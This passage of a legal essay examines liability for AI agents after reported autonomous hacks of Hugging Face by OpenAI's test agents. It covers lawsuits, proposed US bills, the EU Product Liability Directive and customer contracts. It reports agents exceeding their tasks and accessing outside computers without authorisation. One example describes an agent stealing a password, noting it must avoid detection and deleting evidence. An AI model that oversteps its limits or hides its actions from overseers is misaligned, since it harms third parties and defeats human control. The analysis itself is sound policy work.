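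The computer crime law lets a computer's owner or lessee sue. LASST was neither, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a claimant rely on violations of other laws. A private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, provided the organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and did not spend the money on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could still argue that its agents did not cause LASST's loss because LASST chose to respond.

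Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes allegations that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, and that OpenAI's officers or employees caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off the agents' cybersecurity safeguards and give them tasks they could not solve as intended. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its AI had gone rogue before the attack, as the title of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* indicates.

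Both allegations are difficult to prove. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But if a program is legally an instrument, as the Restatement holds, a court has no obvious reason to treat the program's records as the company's knowledge. The allegation about staff is more promising, but it depends on what LASST must prove they knew. By OpenAI's account, nobody there connected its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. The published evidence is therefore weak if LASST must prove that staff knew about the break-in while it was happening. The warnings from May, June and early July help LASST much more if it only has to prove that staff knew the tests might well lead to unauthorised access and went ahead anyway, though that is closer to recklessness than to knowledge as lawyers usually define it.

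The computer crime law therefore stops short of the moral argument, which does not require an operator to know that the damage is happening.

LASST is asking the court for an injunction that would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The ban on knowing access might achieve little, because OpenAI could break into another company's computers by accident without violating it. The ban on unfair practices is more useful because it could apply to how OpenAI runs its tests, even before anyone is harmed. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

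### Claims brought by states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he relies on the same Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Public nuisance covers harmful conditions that affect a community or a considerable number of people. He argues that the possible harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

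Bonta's case depends more on what OpenAI knew about the danger than on what it knew about any particular attack. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his accusation of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", and Grande's *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that he calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". A California appeal court accepted similar reasoning in 2017, when it held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous, whether or not they knew which children it would poison.

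Of the existing claims against OpenAI, public nuisance is closest to the moral argument. It also fits the no-harm reading of the claim, because a court can order someone to end a dangerous condition before it injures anybody. But a sandbox that nothing has escaped from may not count as a nuisance, whereas the lead paint was already in people's homes. Bonta avoids this difficulty by citing actual incidents. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were confirmed cyberattacks. One incident in June involved data from Australian government websites. If staff knew about it before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, that would be strong evidence that they knew outsiders were in danger.

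The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, which a large AI company could easily treat as a routine expense. The state's demand that OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct could matter far more, as could an order to change how it tests its models.

OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests that people in the industry knew about the danger. By mid-November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law or created a nuisance.

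The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that a coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded information from OpenAI about the attack. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance among the ten counts. Florida can therefore fail to prove what OpenAI knew and still win on another count. In September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

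### Separate tests for operators and developers

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Recklessly damaging the computer makes the offence more serious, but the access must still be intentional, which is hard to prove against a company whose AI agent acted outside its instructions.

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend that law to AI agents. According to MeriTalk, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also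 sue to block operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences.

The test for operators is unclear because "reckless" could describe either the agent or the operator. If it describes the agent, a court would have to examine the machine's state of mind, and it is doubtful whether an agent can be reckless. An operator that took every precaution could also be guilty of a crime because its agent behaved "recklessly". If the word describes the operator, the test is very close to the moral argument, because it covers a company that knew the danger and switched the agent on without a good enough reason. Hawley seems to mean the operator, since MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

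The developer test goes further than the moral argument, which applies only to people who knew of the danger. A developer could go to prison for failing to recognise what its agent could do, although many people think prison should be reserved for those who knowingly do wrong. But the test does discourage developers from avoiding evidence, because a developer that ran no trials could still have had reason to know what they would have shown. In the clinic example, the operator test would apply to the company and the developer test to the firm that sold it the agent. OpenAI could face both tests because it built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

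Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue them. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes it as a way for injured people to win damages. The act would therefore matter to the clinic, which bought nothing from the developer. But making developers easier to sue would not by itself address the liability of an operator that had read its own trial report and ignored it.

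Congress could also weaken existing state rules. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would override certain state laws, including some of California's. If AB 316 were among them, small victims such as the clinic would lose its protection and gain little from the federal bill, because losing a set of appointment records comes nowhere near either threshold.

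### Liability for a defective product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a directive from 1985, makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

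The directive addresses the defence that the AI acted on its own in a recital, one of the explanatory statements before the binding articles. Under this recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harmful behaviour. This is very similar to premise 4. Opacity doesn't automatically protect the manufacturer either. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the injured person shows that the product was probably defective, the court must presume that it was, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

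A manufacturer may escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can exclude this defence in some cases. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, even if the manufacturer did not have it. A developer could hardly use this defence for an agent that strayed from its task in 2027, because many agents had already done so in 2026.

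The directive goes beyond the moral argument by making even careful manufacturers liable for dangers they did not know about. The clinic cannot claim under it, however, because only human beings can, and only for death, injury, damage to certain property or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A patient injured because the clinic lost an appointment might have a claim, but normally against the developer rather than the company that ran the agent. The company would count as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the agent outside the developer's control. A model that a developer only tests internally may also fall outside the directive, because the developer has not supplied it to anyone.

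Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. An injured person has to sue under that national law, because a directive binds governments. The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but abandoned it in 2025, so claims against a careless operator depend mostly on each country's ordinary law.

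Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a similar American bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that it would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty, or under strict liability. A business that only used the product could ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer was solvent and could be sued, unless the business was liable in its own right. That exception would be essential in the clinic's case, because without it a company that knew of the danger could leave the developer to answer for the company's decision.

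### The case against wider liability

In Washington, opponents of new rules mostly argue that the rules would make the United States fall behind China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, two Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to stay competitive. Ernst acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating. If liability slows American companies while Chinese ones carry on, it may leave Americans no safer and less able to defend themselves.

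This argument is a reason to think carefully about who should pay, but it does not show that the clinic should. If the whole country gains from rapid progress in AI, the public can share the cost, as it does with vaccines. The argument is also weaker for a company that runs an agent just to save wages, since the company could block the agent's access to outside machines without helping China much.

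Developers of open-weight models have a different worry. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computer and remove its safety restrictions. If developers had to pay for all the harm strangers did with altered copies, many would stop publishing their models. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models because they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the opposite effect.

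The companies' letter was about a ban, but their point about the benefits of open models also applies to liability. The moral argument partly supports the companies. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and runs it is the operator and must answer for that choice. The original developer must answer for publishing the model if it knew that people could easily remove the safeguards and do serious damage, but it may have a good justification. The EU directive similarly treats a person who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, and it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under AB 316, people who modify a model cannot use the defence that it acted autonomously, and the original developer can present evidence that they were at fault.

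The most serious objection concerns criminal intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that criminal law has a place, but that hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. Prosecutors might try to solve this by treating the agent's apparent purpose as the company's. An agent may steal a password, write that it must avoid detection and then delete the evidence. A person who did this would obviously have a guilty mind, but the agent's behaviour does not show that anyone at the company wanted the theft or knew about it. Convicting the company of intentional hacking on that basis could punish it for a state of mind that none of its people had.

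The moral argument does not need this inference. It depends on what the people who decided to run the agent knew, which a prosecutor can investigate from trial reports, emails and minutes. Ohm also recommended strict liability for AI developers, and thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could support civil claims. Courts could then make a company pay without pretending that it had meant to hack anyone, and convict it only if its own people were reckless or worse. Hawley blurs this distinction. He sometimes speaks of companies that make a product recklessly, a standard that suits a criminal statute. But *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that anyone who makes a faulty product must pay for the harm, which is a suitable standard only for compensation.

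### Contracts that pass responsibility to customers

Legislators are considering making developers liable, but some developers are trying to pass the responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. If the company in the example accepted such terms, it might be unable to recover anything from the developer after compensating the clinic.

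The clinic never signed the contract, so the contract cannot take away its right to sue the developer. It can affect only how the developer and the company divide the cost. If the company also promised to reimburse the developer for any claims, the developer could pay the clinic and then recover the money from the company. But if the company went bankrupt, the developer would have to bear the cost itself.

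Such terms can be reasonable when the customer controls the danger. The customer decides whether its agent can reach outside machines, and will be more careful if it has to pay for the harm. The terms are much harder to defend when the developer knew of a flaw that the customer could not find, because the developer then has less reason to fix it. A small business may also have little choice but to accept the terms if every provider offers the same ones.

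Some legislators want to limit these contracts. The AI LEAD Act would stop developers from enforcing terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably restrict liability. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 contains a similar rule and a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Under the EU directive, no contract can exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

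Even a valid contract only changes who pays. A developer that had seen its agent attack outside machines would still have to explain why it sold the agent.
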